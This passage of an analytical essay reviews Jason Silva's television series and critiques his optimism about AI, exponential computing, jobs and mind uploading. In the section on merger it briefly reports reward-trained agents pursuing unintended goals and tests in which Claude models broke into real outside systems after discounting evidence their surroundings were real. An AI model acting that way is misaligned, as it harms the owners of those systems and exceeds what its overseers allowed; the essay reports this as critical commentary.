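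Others had weaker credentials as scientists. For "Liar, Liar", an episode about spotting lies, the announcement listed Janine Driver, who headed a private Body Language Institute, and Barry McManus, a polygraph examiner who worked for a security company. Psychologists have generally found that people do only slightly better than chance when they judge from someone's manner whether he is lying. A viewer who had come to trust the show because of Scholl would have had no easy way to tell that this episode had weaker scientific support.

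The show's admirers could also conclude too much from the tricks. Bend Bulletin's *'Wonder junkie' hosts 'Brain Games'* (2016) said that the series "proves we're not as smart as we think we are", but Hoferer's result doesn't prove that. He ignored everything except the footballs Silva had asked him to count, and he counted them correctly. Inattentional blindness is partly a consequence of being able to concentrate, and a viewer who read the scoreboard might well have lost count.

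On balance, the claim that *Brain Games* introduced a large audience to the science of perception is justified, at least for the episodes on attention and illusion. The complaint that the show simplifies its material is also fair, but it applies mostly to the explanations, and much more to some subjects than others.

Silva told Cablefax that his online followers would discover *Brain Games*, and said, "People watch the show and discover my videos." So a viewer who looked him up in 2014 would soon have found *Shots of Awe*. Silva presented that series too, and it was often about the mind, but it didn't have the television show's researchers and consulting scientists. Viewers who trusted him because of *Brain Games* could easily extend that trust to claims that nobody on the *Brain Games* staff had checked.

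### *Origins: The Journey of Humankind*

Silva's second series for the channel, *Origins*, began on 6 March 2017 and ran for eight episodes. Its premise is that a few discoveries and inventions made humans modern. In its announcement, National Geographic (2017) listed the subjects as fire, medicine, money, war, communication, shelter, exploration and transportation. Asylum Entertainment produced the series. As with *Brain Games*, Silva was the host but not an executive producer.

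Actors performed scripted scenes from history, experts commented on them, and Silva's narration linked the periods. John Boswell, who makes musical montages online under the name Melodysheep, composed the score and edited sequences of sound and image. The result was much like Silva's own films, but with a larger budget and re-enactments instead of stock footage.

The first episode follows fire through four main scenes. Early humans discover a spark in 12,000 BC. In 1232 the Jin dynasty in China uses gunpowder missiles against the Mongols. The Great Fire of London destroys about 13,000 houses in 1666, and in 1926 the American scientist Robert Goddard launches the first modern rocket. The sequence makes a clear story, but some of the announcement's history is poor. People were using fire hundreds of thousands of years before 12,000 BC. The announcement also credits the London fire with starting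 the Industrial Revolution, which began about a century later and had many other causes.

The larger argument has a similar weakness. Fire's importance is easy to show, but the announcement's claim that it mattered more than anything else is much harder to support. The producers of a series with eight subjects have a motive to make that sort of claim about each one. One viewer complained on Rotten Tomatoes' *Origins* page that every episode repeated lines such as "x is the greatest invention of humankind". The same viewer thought the historical events were accurate and well linked, but occasionally found Silva "too theatrical".

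Few professional critics reviewed the series, and Rotten Tomatoes lists no reviews by them. Scarola (2017), in *Nat Geo's 'Origins' Tells the Story of Our Compulsion to Explore*, reviewed an April episode that runs from simple rafts to a solar-powered aeroplane. He admired how it wove its material into a single story about the desire to know more, and called it "ennobling". He also found the writing sometimes "too cheesy" and the story a bit disjointed, and warned that science or history enthusiasts might learn nothing new. Hollywood Soapbox's *Nat Geo explores 'ORIGINS' of humankind with Jason Silva* was friendly, but added "Well, sort of" after its opening promise of answers to some of life's big questions.

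The ideas in *Origins* are very close to those in Silva's films. Another line the Rotten Tomatoes viewer was tired of hearing, "x shaped us, but humans also shaped x", is a fair summary of human-technology co-evolution, the subject of the Hybrid Reality Institute. In the announcement, Silva described human history as a successful rebellion against "our fate in the animal kingdom". He had promised much the same in his pitch for *Turning Into Gods*, but there he placed the transformation in the future. *Origins* is the safer version of his story because historians can argue about what fire and money did, while nobody can yet examine the effects of future technology.

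The series also weakens Silva's image of the caterpillar and the butterfly, because if fire, money and shelter had already remade people, being remade by tools is not new. Morozov raised a similar objection to the Hybrid Age.

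## What Silva says about AI, and the objections

Silva has talked about artificial intelligence since at least 2011, when he called the singularity "an epic metaphor". In 2012 Know Your Meme asked him about Cleverbot, a chatbot that had convinced most people at a test in India that it was human. "Cleverbot is only the beginning!" Silva replied. He expected people to stop asking whether such programs were conscious and to "simply accept" that they were. He said that we can't be sure other people are conscious either, and that we assume they are because they respond to the subtleties of conversation.

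Silva was right about Cleverbot, which looks primitive beside the chatbots of 2026. His argument about consciousness is weaker. We believe other people have minds partly because we know they have brains like ours, not only because of how they talk. A program trained on vast amounts of human writing would give subtle replies whether or not it felt anything. So even if Silva correctly predicted that people will come to believe AI is conscious, they could be wrong.

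In a 2013 New Statesman interview, reprinted as The New Republic's *Viral video philosopher Jason Silva*, Silva looked forward to the end of "the flimsy distinction between user and world", when people would live in a world that is "all mind". He seldom gives dates, but here he suggested that in 50 years (2063) the phone would be a brain implant and its owner would be "living in the Matrix".

Around the start of 2016, Reason published its first interview with Silva, with a headline saying he "Explains Why Robots Won't Destroy the Human Race". The magazine's written introduction doesn't include his explanation, but it mentions that he discussed the ethical dilemmas in *Ex Machina*, his favourite film of the year, in which a robot wins a man's trust, kills her maker and escapes. In 2017 he called AI the "granddaddy" of exponential technologies. A description of his 2019 talk on the streaming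 service Gaia listed AI, virtual reality and psychedelic therapy as forerunners of a world built from imagination, and added, "How we use these powers will determine our fate."

He also began to use AI in his own films. The Next Web described a 2022 series in which he moves through AI-generated hallucinations, shouts about poetry and holds up an iPhone as a monument to human ambition. In 2013 he had hoped for a "technologically-mediated" utopia, but he later took a more modest position that is easier to defend. Claverie (2023), in *The Afterglow of Awe with Jason Silva*, reported that he now called himself a "protopian". He took the word from Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, who uses it for a future that gets a little better each year.

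Silva's publicity is less modest. Simply Life India, a speakers' bureau, advertises a talk by him with the claim that AI gives us "the capacity to fix everything", though the wording may be the bureau's. The advertisement's examples include protein folding, organ printing, cleaning the environment and the digital divide. The first is fair, because AI has transformed the prediction of protein structures, but the digital divide exists largely because some people can't afford technology that others already have.

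Silva's 2026 book is *The Ecstatic States of America: A Manifesto for a New Country of the Mind*. Reason interviewed him again that August and described the book as a fusion of AI and psychedelics that updates the optimism of early Wired and the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a countercultural guide to tools. Silva and his interviewer, Nick Gillespie, spent about seven minutes on AI, eight on robots and fourteen on drugs. They also discussed why he is optimistic in an anxious time, and his childhood in Venezuela as Hugo Chávez came to power.

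### From a $60 million computer to a phone

Silva's most frequent argument is about exponential growth. He told Dare that the computer in your pocket is a thousand times more powerful than a $60 million machine was 40 years earlier. Dare published the interview in 2018, but Silva probably gave it around 2014, since he said he had spent five years in Los Angeles after university and three and a half in New York.

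If the phone costs $600, it is 100,000 times cheaper than the old machine. It is also a thousand times more powerful, so a dollar buys 100 million times as much computing. That is about 26.6 doublings in 40 years, or one every year and a half.

Silva also said that the phone was "a million times cheaper", which would put its price at $60. The gain would then be a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, the same number as in his story about the thirty steps. His starting price looks high too. The Cray-1, the most famous supercomputer of the 1970s, cost a little under $9 million. That price and a $600 phone give about 24 doublings, or one every 20 months. The growth is astonishing on any of these figures, and Silva is right that people tend to underestimate it. He said in 2013 that "linear projections are reflexes", whereas exponential ones "have to be explained".

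Silva then told Dare that the trend would continue until computers were the size of molecules. Forty years of progress in chips makes some further progress likely, but it doesn't show where it will stop. He tried to strengthen the case by tracing the same acceleration back through evolution, from single cells to animals to humans, who then invented "the wheel, and then language". That order is wrong, because language came long before the wheel. Lists like this also tend to show acceleration whether or not it occurred, because we know more about recent events and so include more of them.

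Even if the doubling never stopped, we couldn't conclude that AI would be safe or benefit people, because the curve only measures how much calculation a dollar buys. Cheaper calculation helps a hospital read scans and helps a secret police force search messages, and it doesn't by itself make anyone better at checking what a powerful program is doing. Silva now comes close to admitting this on his website, where he advertises a keynote under the line "Exponential power requires exponential wisdom" and asks whether "our maturity can keep pace". If faster computers reliably led to good outcomes, he wouldn't need to ask for wisdom as well, and he has no curve showing that wisdom grows the way computing power does.

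His medical forecasts show what can go wrong when he applies the curve to something other than chips. When Dare asked him how the human condition would have changed by 2025, Silva predicted that people would upgrade their biology as they upgrade an iPhone, with "software patches" for illnesses and even for ageing, which he called the "Holy Grail". Some of this has begun to happen. In 2023 regulators approved the first medicine based on CRISPR gene editing, a treatment for inherited blood disorders. But 2025 passed without a cure for ageing. Even if biology is a kind of information, as he often says, a faulty change to a person's genes is much harder to reverse than a faulty phone update. Researchers also have to wait years to learn whether a treatment lengthens life.

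### Radio, television and the decline of violence

The New Statesman's interviewer suggested to Silva that technology had begun to harm us, since the internet had become a tool of surveillance and the economic growth behind innovation was also driving climate change. Silva answered, "I think that technology has always been a double-edged sword," and cited Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* as evidence that the world had never been less violent. He said that people had been terrified of radio and television too, and that the writer Steven Johnson had shown that video games exercise the mind. He blamed our "overactive amygdalas", the parts of the brain involved in fear, for keeping our attention on danger.

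This is an argument from a track record. If people have repeatedly predicted disaster from new inventions and have usually been wrong, it makes sense to start out doubting the next prediction. That is a useful habit for anybody who gets their picture of technology from the news.

But Silva chose examples where the fears were exaggerated. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. They were right, and the layer is recovering because governments restricted the gases. Someone who looks only at the recovery might conclude that the warning was foolish, although it helped bring the recovery about. A track record also can't include a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to record it, so it is weakest as evidence against the worst fears about AI.

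The decline of violence doesn't fill the gap. Pinker attributes it mostly to governments, trade and changes in moral outlook, and a lower murder rate can coexist with a growing risk of something much worse, as it did when countries built nuclear weapons. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb argued in 2016 that the largest wars are so rare that several decades without one can't establish a downward trend. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program later counted more deaths from organised violence in 2022 than in any year since 1994.

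Silva's reply also didn't address surveillance. A state could read every citizen's messages and still have very few murders, so Pinker's figures are irrelevant to whether people should worry about their privacy.

### What happened to the farm workers

In 2014 Silva answered worries about jobs with the example of farm work, which largely disappeared without causing lasting mass unemployment. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farming employed 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900 and 1.9 percent in 2000. Machines made food cheaper, people spent what they saved on other things, and the industries that supplied those things hired workers. Hardly anyone in 1900 could have named the jobs their great-grandchildren would do, so our failure to name the jobs of 2100 doesn't show that there won't be any.

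The change took a century, though, which gave many families time to adjust as farmers' children chose other work. Silva can't easily assume AI will allow as much time while also telling audiences that technology moves far faster than they expect. Also, tractors replaced muscle and left people's other abilities in demand, whereas his bureau's text says that AI is "superseding human capacities" in general. If that is right, machines might do the new jobs too, leaving displaced workers without the alternatives that farm workers had.

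Early evidence from the AI era is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. The absence of widespread displacement so far supports Silva's view, but the long-run average may not reassure young people who can't get a first job.

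Silva has another answer, which is hard to reconcile with the farming story. In 2013 he predicted such abundance that "the capitalist underpinnings of society" would disappear and people would be "liberated". Nobody in that future would need the new jobs, but people would still need a share of what the machines produce, and for that he relied on falling prices. When people say that new technology is only for the rich, he told the New Statesman, he replies, "yeah, just like cellphones." That is a good reply about phones, which spread through poor countries very quickly. But people who have lost their wages still have rent to pay, and they need an income before falling prices can help them much.

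### "Minds like ours were made for merger"

Silva doesn't think AI can be our rival, because he doesn't think it is separate from us. He used the line about merger in 2013, and in 2026 his website describes technology as "imagination made material" rather than an external force acting on humanity.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a more careful case for a similar idea in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts in a notebook, including the address of a museum he wants to visit. He always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he uses it as other people use memory. Many people use their phones in much the same way, so Silva's claim that we have already merged with our tools is defensible.

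But Otto's notebook never does anything by itself, while an AI agent chooses the steps toward a goal someone gives it. Its developers can't write out every step in advance, so they train it by rewarding good results, and it may learn to pursue something that earns the reward but isn't what they wanted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and nothing in the account suggests that the models hate people, but they did things the testers had not intended.

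Silva sometimes adds that technology is natural, so there is "nothing unnatural" about people becoming something else. He rejects this kind of reasoning in *Immortalism*, where he treats ageing as natural but still worth abolishing. By the same standard, AI could be natural and still be dangerous.

### The dangers he grants

Silva admits that technology can do harm. The New Statesman's writer found him realistic "to a degree" about "growing pains", though he went on to discuss distraction, such as people walking into a museum and looking at their phones. His later publicity is more serious. The bureau's text says that humans must "steward this power in the right direction", and his website advises people to use AI as a partner, not as "a replacement self".

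In these remarks, Silva doesn't say what anyone should do about AI. He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on AI regulation or AI safety research, and his website mentions neither. Temperament may be part of the reason. In 2010 he read Danaylov a credo by the Imaginary Foundation, an art and design project. It expresses a commitment to acknowledge problems without letting them "dominate our thinking", and a preference for creating solutions over protesting. People who think this way have done plenty of good work, but safety researchers have to let a problem dominate their thinking for years to produce a solution.

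Silva has argued for caution with psychedelic drugs. He told the New Statesman that people should take them only in controlled conditions, and compared them to an aeroplane: "I want a pilot who's been trained." That is roughly the case for licensing. If he thinks AI is more powerful than any drug, he has a reason to want at least as much care with it, but he doesn't seem to have said so publicly.

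### Minds without bodies

The deepest disagreement between Silva and people who fear AI is about what would count as a disaster. He told Dare that he wanted a future in which sentience is "no longer housed in a rotting vessel" and we can "salvage all of our minds". In 2014 he took up the transcension hypothesis, a conjecture by the futurist John Smart that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller and denser computers and so vanish from view. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, but they may simply not exist, and we can't tell from the lack of signs which explanation is right. The hypothesis appeals to Silva because it makes leaving the body the normal next step for intelligent life.

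He therefore seems willing to accept a future without biological humans, as long as minds survive. Many people who worry about AI see the end of biological humanity as the catastrophe they want to prevent. Some of them think that a copy of a person in a computer would be somebody else, and that the original would have died. Others would object that nobody has asked the billions of people who like having bodies whether they want to give them up.

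Silva could answer that he wants to rescue people, not replace them, and that a mind that still thinks and loves has lost nothing important. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but it depends on the new minds being conscious. In 2012 he expected people to accept any machine as conscious if it talked well enough. A civilisation that used this test could replace everyone with programs that felt nothing but still told each other that the move had succeeded.
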